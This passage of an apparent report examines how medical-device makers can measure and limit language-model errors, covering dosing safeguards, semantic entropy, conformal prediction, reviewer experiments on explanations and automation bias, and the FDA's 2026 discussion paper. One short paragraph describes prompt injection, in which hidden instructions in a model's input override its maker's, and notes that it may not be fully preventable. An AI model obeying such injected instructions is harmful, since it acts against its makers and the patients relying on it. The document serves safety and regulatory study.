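The group also wanted makers to set an acceptable hallucination rate before approval, monitor it afterwards, and publish the conditions under which a product is more likely to invent or omit something. The same error can be more or less dangerous depending on where the text is used. A false statement in a summary for a large clinical meeting reaches many people, and one in a patient's record may mislead clinicians for years.

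Accurate advice from SmartGuideline would also be a warning sign if it appeared nowhere in the system's approved sources, because the system would have relied on the general model's knowledge, which nobody has validated for medical use. Participants considered such cases especially hard to detect.

Researchers have compared the tradeoff between hallucinations and omissions to the one between false positives and false negatives in a diagnostic test, where a stricter threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. SmartGuideline's revision shows that a tool can reduce omissions without increasing hallucinations. Its omissions fell from 8.5% to 1.1% and no hallucinations appeared, probably in part because the tool had more drug data to search.

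### Restricted inputs and outputs

The software that extracts a rate for testing can also stay in the finished pump, where it blocks any rate that isn't in the approved table. The maker can also restrict the input by having the nurse choose the drug and patient group from lists, so that rewording a question cannot change the patient group from infant to adult.

These limits make answers depend less on how a question is worded, block questions outside the intended use, and stop extreme values, but they miss errors that look valid. A cap of 10 millilitres an hour does not stop an answer of 8 when the limit for that drug is 5, and a nurse can still pick the wrong patient group. A check that reads only the first number would also pass "10, or double that if the patient is in pain". A fixed template for the whole sentence prevents such additions but leaves the model very little to contribute.

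### UpDoc: a fixed protocol behind a conversation

UpDoc, an insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, takes this approach further by keeping the dose calculation separate from the conversation. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281, and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry classifies it as a drug dose calculator. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a Conversation Service and a separate Clinical Service. A dose adjustment works roughly like this:

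1. A clinician enters the treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad.
3. The software calculates the next dose from the plan and the reported data.
4. The app gives the patient the new dose, or tells them to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or seek medical attention.

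The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes two more safeguards. A single adjustment can change the dose by at most 20% unless the clinician decides otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The FDA also approved a plan for later changes. UpDoc can make these changes without a new application as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

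This design prevents a language model from inventing a dose. The remaining danger is that the model extracts the wrong facts and passes them on, as Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out. If a patient says "118" and the app records 180, the dosing rule would be applied correctly to a false reading. For a patient on 20 units, the 20% limit holds the next dose to 24, but if the error recurs, three increases in a row would bring it to almost 35 units unless the clinician's maximum stops it first. The model could also fail to record a symptom mentioned in passing, and then the lock would never engage.

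Reading each value back for confirmation would catch many such errors, and a connected glucose meter removes the need for the conversation. The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and its ease of use, but ran no clinical tests for the clearance. The public documents give no error rate for the conversation.

Sources disagree on whether UpDoc counts as an authorised generative AI device. UpDoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared the first software medical device to use patient-facing large language models, and Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* identifies this as the December clearance. But after the discussion paper came out in August, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI-enabled device.

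The FDA's documents for K253281 mention neither language models nor generative AI, so they do not show whether the clearance covers a language-model function. In June, Innolitics could not tell whether the company meant K253281 or a newer clearance. By August, Innolitics treated K253281 as the clearance of a narrow language-model function.

The two statements may rest on different definitions. In its 2024 discussion paper, the FDA reserved the term "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative models are "integral". It may not consider them integral to UpDoc, because fixed rules determine the dose. Neither the agency nor the company has confirmed this explanation. The FDA's list of AI devices doesn't settle the question, because the agency compiles it mainly from AI-related terms in public summaries. Either way, the clearance is a precedent for a conversational system that relies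 on fixed dosing rules, not for a model that chooses the dose.

### Agreement across several runs

If the model itself has to supply the answer, the product can run it several times on the same question and keep the most common answer. If each run independently has a 90% chance of giving the right rate, the chance that at least three of five are right is 99.1%.

This calculation assumes that the model errs at random on every question. If a model instead always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and the other 10% wrongly, voting leaves its error rate at 10%. Voting over several runs therefore reduces errors that come from sampling, but not those that come from a wrong table or something false the model has learned. Real products have both kinds of error, so a maker has to measure the benefit on its own questions.

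How much the runs agree is also informative. If five out of ten runs give 10 and the others give 100, that is a good reason for the product not to answer.

### Why token probability is a poor guide

The probability that a model assigns to a token measures how likely the model is to write it, not how likely the resulting statement is to be true. Using this probability to decide when to refuse would take less computation, but it could be misleading. In the earlier temperature example, the token "10" had a probability of 50.6% at one setting and 86.7% at another, although it was the correct rate both times. If a mistake is common in the training text, the model may write it with high probability.

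Wording and length also distort the probability a model assigns to an answer. The model splits probability among the replies "10", "ten" and "no more than 10", though they mean the same thing to the nurse. A 20-token answer in which each token has a probability of 95% has a joint probability of only 36%, even if the answer is entirely correct.

A confidence score is calibrated if about 90% of answers with a score of 90% are right. A maker can check this on questions with known answers and adjust the score, but the adjusted score may no longer be calibrated after a model update or in a new hospital. Under draft Annex 22, drug manufacturers would log such scores, where applicable, and consider marking very uncertain results as undecided.

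### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which researchers at the University of Oxford developed, avoids the problem of wording. The software samples several answers and groups those that mean the same, usually with a second model that checks whether each answer implies the other. It then calculates

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. If all ten answers give a limit of 10, the entropy is 0, however differently they express it. With nine answers of 10 and one of 100 it is 0.47, and with an even split it is 1. The maker chooses a threshold above which the product declines to answer.

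The method detects answers that the model makes up differently each time, but it misses errors that the model repeats. An assistant that reads the adult table on every run gives 100 all ten times, so its entropy is 0. The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. A second model that groups 10 and 100 together would hide the most dangerous disagreement. For the pump, the software that checks rates against the answer key can do the grouping.

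A technical file that uses the term "semantic entropy" needs to define it. The MHRA reports a semantic entropy of 7 for SmartGuideline and interprets it as low consistency in exact wording, but the method is meant to ignore differences in wording. The formula above cannot give more than 3.3 for ten answers, so AutoMedica must have calculated something else.

### Conformal methods and what they guarantee

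Conformal prediction turns almost any confidence score into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. The maker first collects *n* calibration questions with known answers. For each one it calculates a score *s* that is high when the model gave the correct answer little support, for instance 1 minus the share of runs that produced it. Then it sorts the scores and takes as its threshold *q* the one in position

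*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where *α* is the error rate it will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question *x*, the set *C*(*x*) contains every answer whose score is no higher than *q*, and

P(correct answer is in *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − *α*

With 99 calibration questions and *α* = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every rate that at least 15% of the runs gave. If 14 of 20 runs give 10, four give 20 and two give 100, the set is {10, 20}. A product designed to answer only when the set contains a single rate would decline here.

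The guarantee holds for any model, because a bad one produces larger sets. It requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, which roughly means that it could have been one of them. A new hospital or an updated model breaks that assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so the error rate could be much higher for infants than for adults unless the maker calibrates for infants separately.

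When a product refuses some questions, its error rate can be higher among the ones it answers. Out of 1,000 questions, a 5% error rate allows 50 sets that miss the right answer. If the product answers only the 400 questions whose set contains one rate, all 50 misses could be among them, which would make 12.5% of its answers wrong. To limit errors among the answers nurses see, a maker can set its refusal rule first and then test it on new questions.

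Longer texts have too many possible wordings to list in a set. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed splitting an answer into separate claims and deleting those below a calibrated confidence threshold. The guarantee then covers the chance that all the remaining claims are correct, again on average and for exchangeable questions. But deleting a claim may make the text more dangerous, for example if the method removes "for adults only" and keeps "the limit is 100".

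According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper treats both false confidence and excessive refusal as faults. A maker should therefore report how often its product declines to answer alongside the error rate, since it can lower either rate by letting the other rise.

### Certified robustness and why text is different

Conformal methods cover the average question. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for one particular input, such as a chest X-ray that a classifier labels "normal". The software makes thousands of copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this label cannot change for any alteration of the image smaller than

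*R* = (*σ*/2) [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

Here *p*_A is a lower bound on the winning label's probability under noise, and *p*_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The software estimates both bounds from the copies, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of statistical confidence, such as 99.9%.

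With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, *σ* = 0.25, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.58. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An alteration of size 0.58 spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each pixel by 0.0026, less than one step on a scale of 256 grey levels. More noise can increase the radius but makes the image harder to classify. The guarantee covers only the stability of the label, so a wrong label can be certified with the same radius as a correct one.

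Free text lacks a suitable measure of distance, which is also a problem for formal proofs. Adding noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model does not provide such a measure. The software also has to count votes among the outputs, but a thousand free-text answers may all differ.

Some methods for text delete words at random instead of adding noise. Suppose each copy of a question keeps each word with a probability of 10%, and 95% of the copies lead to the same answer. Replacing one word affects at most 10% of the copies, and replacing *k* words affects at most 1 − 0.9ᵏ of them. Five replacements affect at most 41%, so the original answer still wins with at least 54% of the votes. But if the question has 20 words, the model receives only two on average, far too few to work out an infusion rate. The certificate would also cover replacing "infant" with "adult", which should change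 the answer.

In a prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in a model's input override those of its maker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that such attacks may never be fully preventable, so makers also have to limit the damage a successful one can do.

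## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

None of these measures stops every wrong answer, so makers also rely on people to catch the rest, such as an engineer who checks a drafted specification or a nurse who reads a rate before setting the pump. A maker that lists explanations as a risk control assumes that they improve this checking. The argument has four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful.
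2. The reviewer understands it.
3. It makes wrong outputs easier to tell from right ones.
4. A reviewer who notices an error corrects or rejects the output.

The first premise often fails because models tend to omit from their explanations the hints that changed their answers. The other three concern people, and each can fail even if the explanation is faithful. Suppose the pump assistant correctly states that it used the adult table. A tired nurse may not realise what that means for an infant, may find the mention of a table reassuring, or may notice the problem and assume the software is right.

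### What a change in detection is worth

Suppose a language model drafts 1,000 documents, 50 of them contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches 60% of those. The expected number of errors that escape is

escaped errors = drafts × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

which gives 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 20. An explanation changes the detection rate, while most robustness measures change the error rate:

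| Scenario | Drafts with a serious error | Reviewer catches | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| The explanation exposes errors | 50 | 75% | 12.5 |
| The explanation persuades the reviewer | 50 | 45% | 27.5 |
| A more robust tool makes half as many errors | 25 | 60% | 10 |
| The same tool, but reviewers relax | 25 | 40% | 15 |

An explanation can therefore leave the maker worse off than no explanation. To match the more robust tool, an explanation would have to raise detection to 80%. Halving the error rate also gives more protection against careless review, because reviewers would have to catch fewer than 20% of errors before they missed more than at the start.

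Experiments often report only the average accuracy of people who work with an AI, which can hide a drop in the share of its errors they catch. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, its users accept 75% of the right answers and correct 60% of the wrong ones, so 72 final decisions are right. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right answers but correct only 30% of the wrong ones. This raises the number of right decisions to 82, but uncaught model errors also rise, from 8 to 14. The explanations may still be worth using in diagnosis, because wrong decisions fall from 28 to 18 overall. They do more harm than good in drafting, where rejecting a correct draft only wastes time but an accepted error can end up in the product.

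### Experiments before language models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Unaided, they were right 73.0% of the time. In six further cases they saw an AI model's ratings, and about half also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions the model had relied on. The researchers had deliberately biased the models used in three of the six cases.

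The normal model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. This 2.3-point difference was not significant, and its 95% interval, from −2.7 to 7.2, is compatible with a modest benefit but not with one large enough to offset the 11.3-point loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. This is a good test of the last three premises because the heat maps revealed the fault, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. According to Sarah Jabbour, clinicians have to understand what a heat map is meant to convey as well as what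 it shows. It is fairly hard to tell from a highlighted collarbone that a model is relying on the patient's age.

Heat maps also added little to a more accurate model in a smaller study of 35 neurosurgeons. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this study among the most reliable. The surgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

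In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a flaw in earlier studies that had credited explanations with improving people's performance. The AI alone was more accurate than the people it helped, so participants would have done best by always agreeing with it. They therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, and recruited 1,626 online workers to judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT).

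On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant improvement over the confidence score on any of the three tasks, which were beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions. When the AI was wrong, explaining its recommended answer lowered people's accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions. It raised their accuracy on book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there unaided. Showing arguments for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure made people agree with it less often but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

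### Explanations written by language models

A language model can state its reasons in sentences, which should make the second premise easier to meet. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

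*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit from explanations. The researchers gave 80 people ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, chosen so that 60% of the answers were right. Participants who also read the model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. Only the group that read explanations scored higher than the model's 60%.

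*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a larger experiment, in which 308 US adults answered difficult yes-or-no questions about facts. They saw responses from a language model that were wrong half the time, and the researchers varied whether each response contained an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The three studies disagree about whether explanations help people catch a model's errors:

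| Study | What counts as catching an error | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Giving a different diagnosis | 69% to 75% | 70% |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic | Giving the right answer | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Giving the right answer | 21.8% | 17.2% |

Spitzer and colleagues credit the step-by-step reasoning with helping radiologists judge when to override the model. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw the list of five, but about as often as those who saw little more than a diagnosis. The gain over that last group seems to come from radiologists following correct diagnoses somewhat more often and from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%, compared with 75%). On cases where all the versions of its output were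 equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, though a regression that adjusted for the model's correctness still found one. The rejection rates are also based on only four or five wrong diagnoses per format.

The radiologists may not have examined the reasoning closely, because they followed a correct diagnosis 90.8% of the time when its reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also reports that biased output greatly reduced the help doctors got from a model, and that adding a chain of thought did not fix this.

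The logic result is harder to dismiss, although each group had only 20 people and even the best group missed more than half of the model's errors. Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%).

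The difference probably arises because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. People who face a hard factual question lack the facts, so they can judge only whether the explanation sounds right. An engineer comparing a drafted requirement with its source document has the information needed to check it, while a nurse asking about an unfamiliar drug does not.

### Contradictions and citations

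An explanation can help a reviewer only if explanations of wrong answers look different from explanations of right ones. Sometimes they do, because the explanation of a wrong answer contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, one wrong response stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. A newer model that contradicts itself less often would remove this warning sign unless it also made fewer errors.

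Links to sources worked better than explanations in the same experiment, lowering agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. With both an explanation and sources, agreement was 76.9%, so the explanation seems to have cancelled most of the benefit. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which a product cannot guarantee. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own errors but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

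When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support for the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The comparison was not randomised, because the physicians judged the support themselves, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more tempting. Still, these physicians had considered whether the sources supported the answer, as a reviewer should, and this led many of them to abandon a correct answer.

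The two studies are consistent if a source helps reviewers catch an error when it contradicts the answer, but makes the error harder to see when it seems to support the answer. The adult table would seem to support the pump assistant's answer of 100, making that error harder to see.

### Whether reviewers act on their doubts

Reviewers who find a flaw in the reasoning usually reject the answer. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians rejected the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model in 50 cases because it was circular or invented. In 49 of those cases, they also declined to rank the model's final output first. The physicians were ranking outputs for a study rather than making decisions about patients, but the results suggest that the fourth premise is not the weakest.

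More often, reviewers don't doubt the AI's output at all. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

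Training in AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

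People can also ignore good advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had 101 US physicians write treatment plans, some with access to GPT-5.4. Access improved the plans, but physicians often left out the model's valuable recommendations and still scored lower than many AI systems alone. A review step can therefore remove correct content as well as let errors through, and a maker that counts only escaped errors will not detect the lost content.

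Warning reviewers about likely errors may help them more than explaining the model's outputs. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy score and a traffic light based on the average of three models from other families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal showed which recommendations to examine closely but did not explain any of them. The trial did not compare the signal with an explanation or show which part of the signal helped.

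Because results differ so much by task, a maker that wants to count explanations as a safeguard in its risk file has to test them on its own reviewers. It can plant errors in realistic drafts, randomly give half of the reviewers the explanations, and count the errors each group catches and the correct passages each group wrongly rejects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 60% to 75%, it needs about 150 planted errors in each group. It needs more if each reviewer handles several, because one person's results tend to be similar. Surveying reviewers on whether they like the explanations can't replace this test, because in the puzzle experiment explanations raised confidence without raising accuracy.

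### What opaque drafts cost engineers

Most of these experiments concern diagnosis or general knowledge, while the evidence on technical drafting comes mainly from interviews. For *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025), Shah, Hussein and colleagues interviewed ten engineers who turn written requirements into designs in fields such as aerospace, cars, energy and medical devices. The engineers had used tools including ChatGPT and DiagramGPT to draft design diagrams, and three had stopped using them.

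Nine of the ten participants complained that the tools did not show how they had produced a diagram. The engineers had to trace each part back to the requirements by hand and hold review meetings, and some firms added a formal phase to their project plans for checking AI output. One participant in telecoms described a design phase planned for two weeks that took nearly six. Another thought that checking the output took longer than doing the work manually. Colleagues also interpreted the same diagram differently and argued about it. One engineer's team did not show AI drafts to outside stakeholders because it could not explain them.

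The feature the engineers wanted most was automatic source tracing, so that clicking on a component would show the exact requirement it came from. They also asked for:

- reasons for including or leaving out a component, stated in terms of the standards of their own field;
- built-in checks against standards such as ISO 13485, which covers quality management for medical devices;
- comments, discussion threads and a version history attached to each diagram;
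- immediate updates when somebody changes a requirement.

Shah and colleagues attribute the delays to the lack of explanations, but the interviews cannot separate this cause from inaccurate output. In power grids, for example, a "load balancer" redistributes electrical load, whereas in general software it distributes network traffic. A tool that confuses the two produces a wrong diagram, which the engineer would have to correct even if the tool explained its output well. Firms in regulated industries would also have to review the drafts with or without explanations. The researchers recruited a small sample through LinkedIn, and the hoped-for savings of days or weeks are participants' guesses about untested features.

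The request for source tracing is still consistent with the experiments. Unlike a general justification, a link to a requirement gives the engineer two texts to compare, much as a logic question lets a reader check the argument.

### Errors of omission

Several of the engineers' worst examples were omissions by the tools. One tool missed a requirement that the system pause. Another left out interactions between a car's braking system and its central controller. In medical device projects, tools left out timeouts and the steps for escalating an alert, both of which can affect patient safety.

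An explanation accounts for what a model wrote, so a reviewer can ask where a wrong alarm limit came from, but nothing prompts the reviewer to ask about a limit the draft leaves out. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to find.

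An explanation may make an incomplete answer look complete. In the radiology trial, participants who saw five possible diagnoses adopted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, far more often than those who saw one diagnosis, with or without the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors mistake a list of options for a complete one and stop considering other diagnoses.

In *First, do NOHARM*, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in medical advice from 20 language models and four clinical search tools. To identify omissions, the researchers used specialists' ratings of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug, across 100 real requests for specialist advice. The share of omissions depends on how many actions the specialists considered essential, and it may differ for technical documents.

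If 40 of the 50 serious errors in the 1,000 drafts were omissions and reviewers caught 60% of each kind, they would miss 16 omissions and 4 false statements. An explanation that exposed every false statement but no omissions would reduce the number of missed errors only from 20 to 16. Asking a model for a complete answer may help more, but in Wu and colleagues' tests, this improved the general models' answers and made the clinical search tools' answers worse.

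Checks that find omissions start from something other than the draft:

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Follow each requirement to the part of the draft that meets it | A written requirement that the draft ignores | A requirement that nobody wrote down |
| Compare the draft with a list of legal duties and known hazards | A listed duty or hazard that the draft does not cover | A hazard that is new or specific to the product |
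| Compare the draft with one that somebody wrote independently | A point that only one of the authors thought of | A point that both overlooked |

Some of the engineers already used a version of the first check. They kept a traceability matrix, a table that links requirements to parts of the design, and used it to find behaviour that a tool had left out even though the requirement was in its input. Working from the requirements to the diagram in this way reveals missing components. Automatic source tracing, as the engineers described it, starts with a click on a component in the diagram, so it can reveal invented components but not missing ones.

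If Purolea's AI-written documents never mentioned process validation, a traceability matrix would not have helped the company, because the matrix would have had no row for it. A checklist drawn from the FDA's manufacturing rules would have included process validation.

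## Verification from first requirement to use in the field

A checklist of legal duties or known hazards helps only if a procedure sets out who works through it and when. For an AI drafting tool, that procedure starts before anyone uses the tool, with a written statement of its purpose. Suppose a company that makes insulin pumps wants a language model to draft entries for the pump's risk file. This example, including its figures, is invented.

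### An assistant that drafts hazard entries

An insulin pump delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin of a person with diabetes. One hazard in its risk file is too little insulin. The hazardous situation is that the patient sleeps for six hours without insulin because the tube is blocked and the alarm fails to sound. The harm is ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

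The company defines the intended use narrowly. The assistant drafts hazard entries from an engineer's description of one pump component, and a risk engineer reviews every entry. It does not estimate probability or severity, choose risk controls or judge whether the list is complete. The last exclusion matters most because a missing entry can leave a hazard without any control, whereas a false one wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time. The tests therefore have to concentrate on omissions.

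The company specifies how much the wording will vary and how many hazards the assistant may miss: "When engineers describe the same components in five different wordings, each set of drafts shall contain at least 95% of the hazards on the reference list, including every hazard that could kill someone." Without these limits, a requirement that the assistant "shall be robust to changes in wording" could not be tested. The 95% comes from a trial in which pairs of engineers working without the assistant found 93% of the hazards on a similar list. A lower threshold could have admitted a tool that finds fewer hazards than engineers do without it.

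The requirement for explanation reads, "Each entry shall link to the sentence in the description on which it depends, or state that it comes from general knowledge." The second option is needed because the model may have learned about blocked tubes from texts on other pumps. Requiring a link to a sentence in the description would then produce a false explanation.

To test the links, an engineer edits the linked sentence so that the hazard no longer exists. For example, if the description mentions a Bluetooth connection, the assistant might draft an entry about an attacker who sends a false dose. After the engineer changes the sentence to "the pump has no wireless connection", that entry should disappear. The company tests only hazards that depend on a single sentence, and requires the entry to disappear in at least 90 of 100 cases.

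The company collects 400 hazards as test data from the risk files of its earlier pumps, from complaints and recalls, and from two engineers who have not seen any drafts. Eighty of these hazards could be fatal. The company uses half of the list for a first test and keeps the other half locked away. Public recall notices may have been in the model's training data, so the confidential files are better evidence.

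In the first test, the assistant finds 192 of 200 hazards from the original descriptions but only 171 from the worst rewording. It had skipped alarms that engineers mentioned near the end of a long text. The company replaces the free text with a form that has separate fields for power, alarms, software and connections, then tests the new version on the locked half. The worst wording now yields 193 hazards, and no wording misses any of the 40 fatal ones. In the link test, 93 of 100 entries disappear as they should.

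The assistant passes, and the robustness line of the traceability table reads:

| Risk | Requirement | Acceptance criterion | Test data | Result | Condition of release | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts omit a hazard because of how an engineer worded the description | R-07: coverage holds across five wordings | At least 95% of hazards and all fatal ones, in every wording | 200 held-back hazards, 40 of them fatal | Worst wording: 193 (96.5%), all 40 fatal ones found. Pass | Engineers list hazards themselves before they open the draft | Monthly rerun; log of hazards that engineers add |

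An auditor can trace a risk to its evidence, or a failed rerun to the risk it affects. The release condition exists because catching all 40 fatal hazards is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 7%.

The person who signs the release approves one specific combination of model version, prompt, form and sampling settings. After that, engineers log every entry they reject and every hazard they add to the drafts. If they gradually add fewer hazards, the drafts may have improved or the engineers may have stopped looking. To find out which, the company can occasionally delete a known hazard from a draft and see whether anyone notices, as long as somebody restores it before the file is final.

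### Qualifying the tools of development

Device makers have to validate software used in their quality system even if it never reaches a patient. ISO 13485, the quality management standard that US device rules have incorporated since February 2026, requires this before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk. The company validates a particular use of the software, so the same chatbot needs hardly any evidence to reword a staff notice but a great deal to draft hazard entries.

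FDA guidance from September 2025 on software for production and quality systems follows the same logic. The manufacturer identifies the intended use, determines whether a failure could foreseeably endanger safety, chooses tests to match that risk, and keeps a record. The tests can follow a script or let an experienced user try to break the tool.

It is less clear how this applies to language models. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that speakers at a legal conference in December 2025 wanted the agency to explain how it will regulate models that firms use in development or manufacture but do not build into the product. The Purolea letter, four months later, settled only that the quality unit has to review what such tools write.

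In aviation, a software tool must be qualified if it replaces or automates a step and nobody verifies its output. A firm that checked all of a tool's output could therefore skip most of the qualification work, but the pump company could not, because checking the entries in a draft does not reveal which ones are missing.

### The FDA's discussion paper

If the model is part of the pump, a regulator may have to judge the evidence before the pump goes on sale. The most detailed official treatment of that evidence is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. It is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that the paper proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations for future applications, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Law360's *FDA 'Competency'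 Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

The FDA's discussion paper contains 26 questions. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they offer competing advice. Reuter (2026) reported in early November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the agency plans to develop a policy. That may take a while. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points to a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, and the main guidance took years to follow. Practice moved faster than guidance then, and makers may again learn from individual clearances what the FDA accepts.

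### Two axes of risk

The paper sorts the functions of a device by two questions: how independently does the function act, and how bad are the consequences if somebody relies on a wrong output? The first axis has four stages:

- information that does not direct the user, such as a score for future heart risk;
- information that directs an action, such as telling a patient to go to an emergency department;
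- action under a clinician's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The second axis runs from limited to severe harm. In the examples that Innolitics reproduces, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high, although both only provide information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The infusion pump's bedside assistant would rank high because a nurse may act directly on the rate it gives.

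Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive in the FDA's view. A chat can begin with general information and drift into telling the patient what to do, so the agency wants to assess realistic conversations as well as single answers. Sending everyone to hospital and sending too few patients both count as faults.

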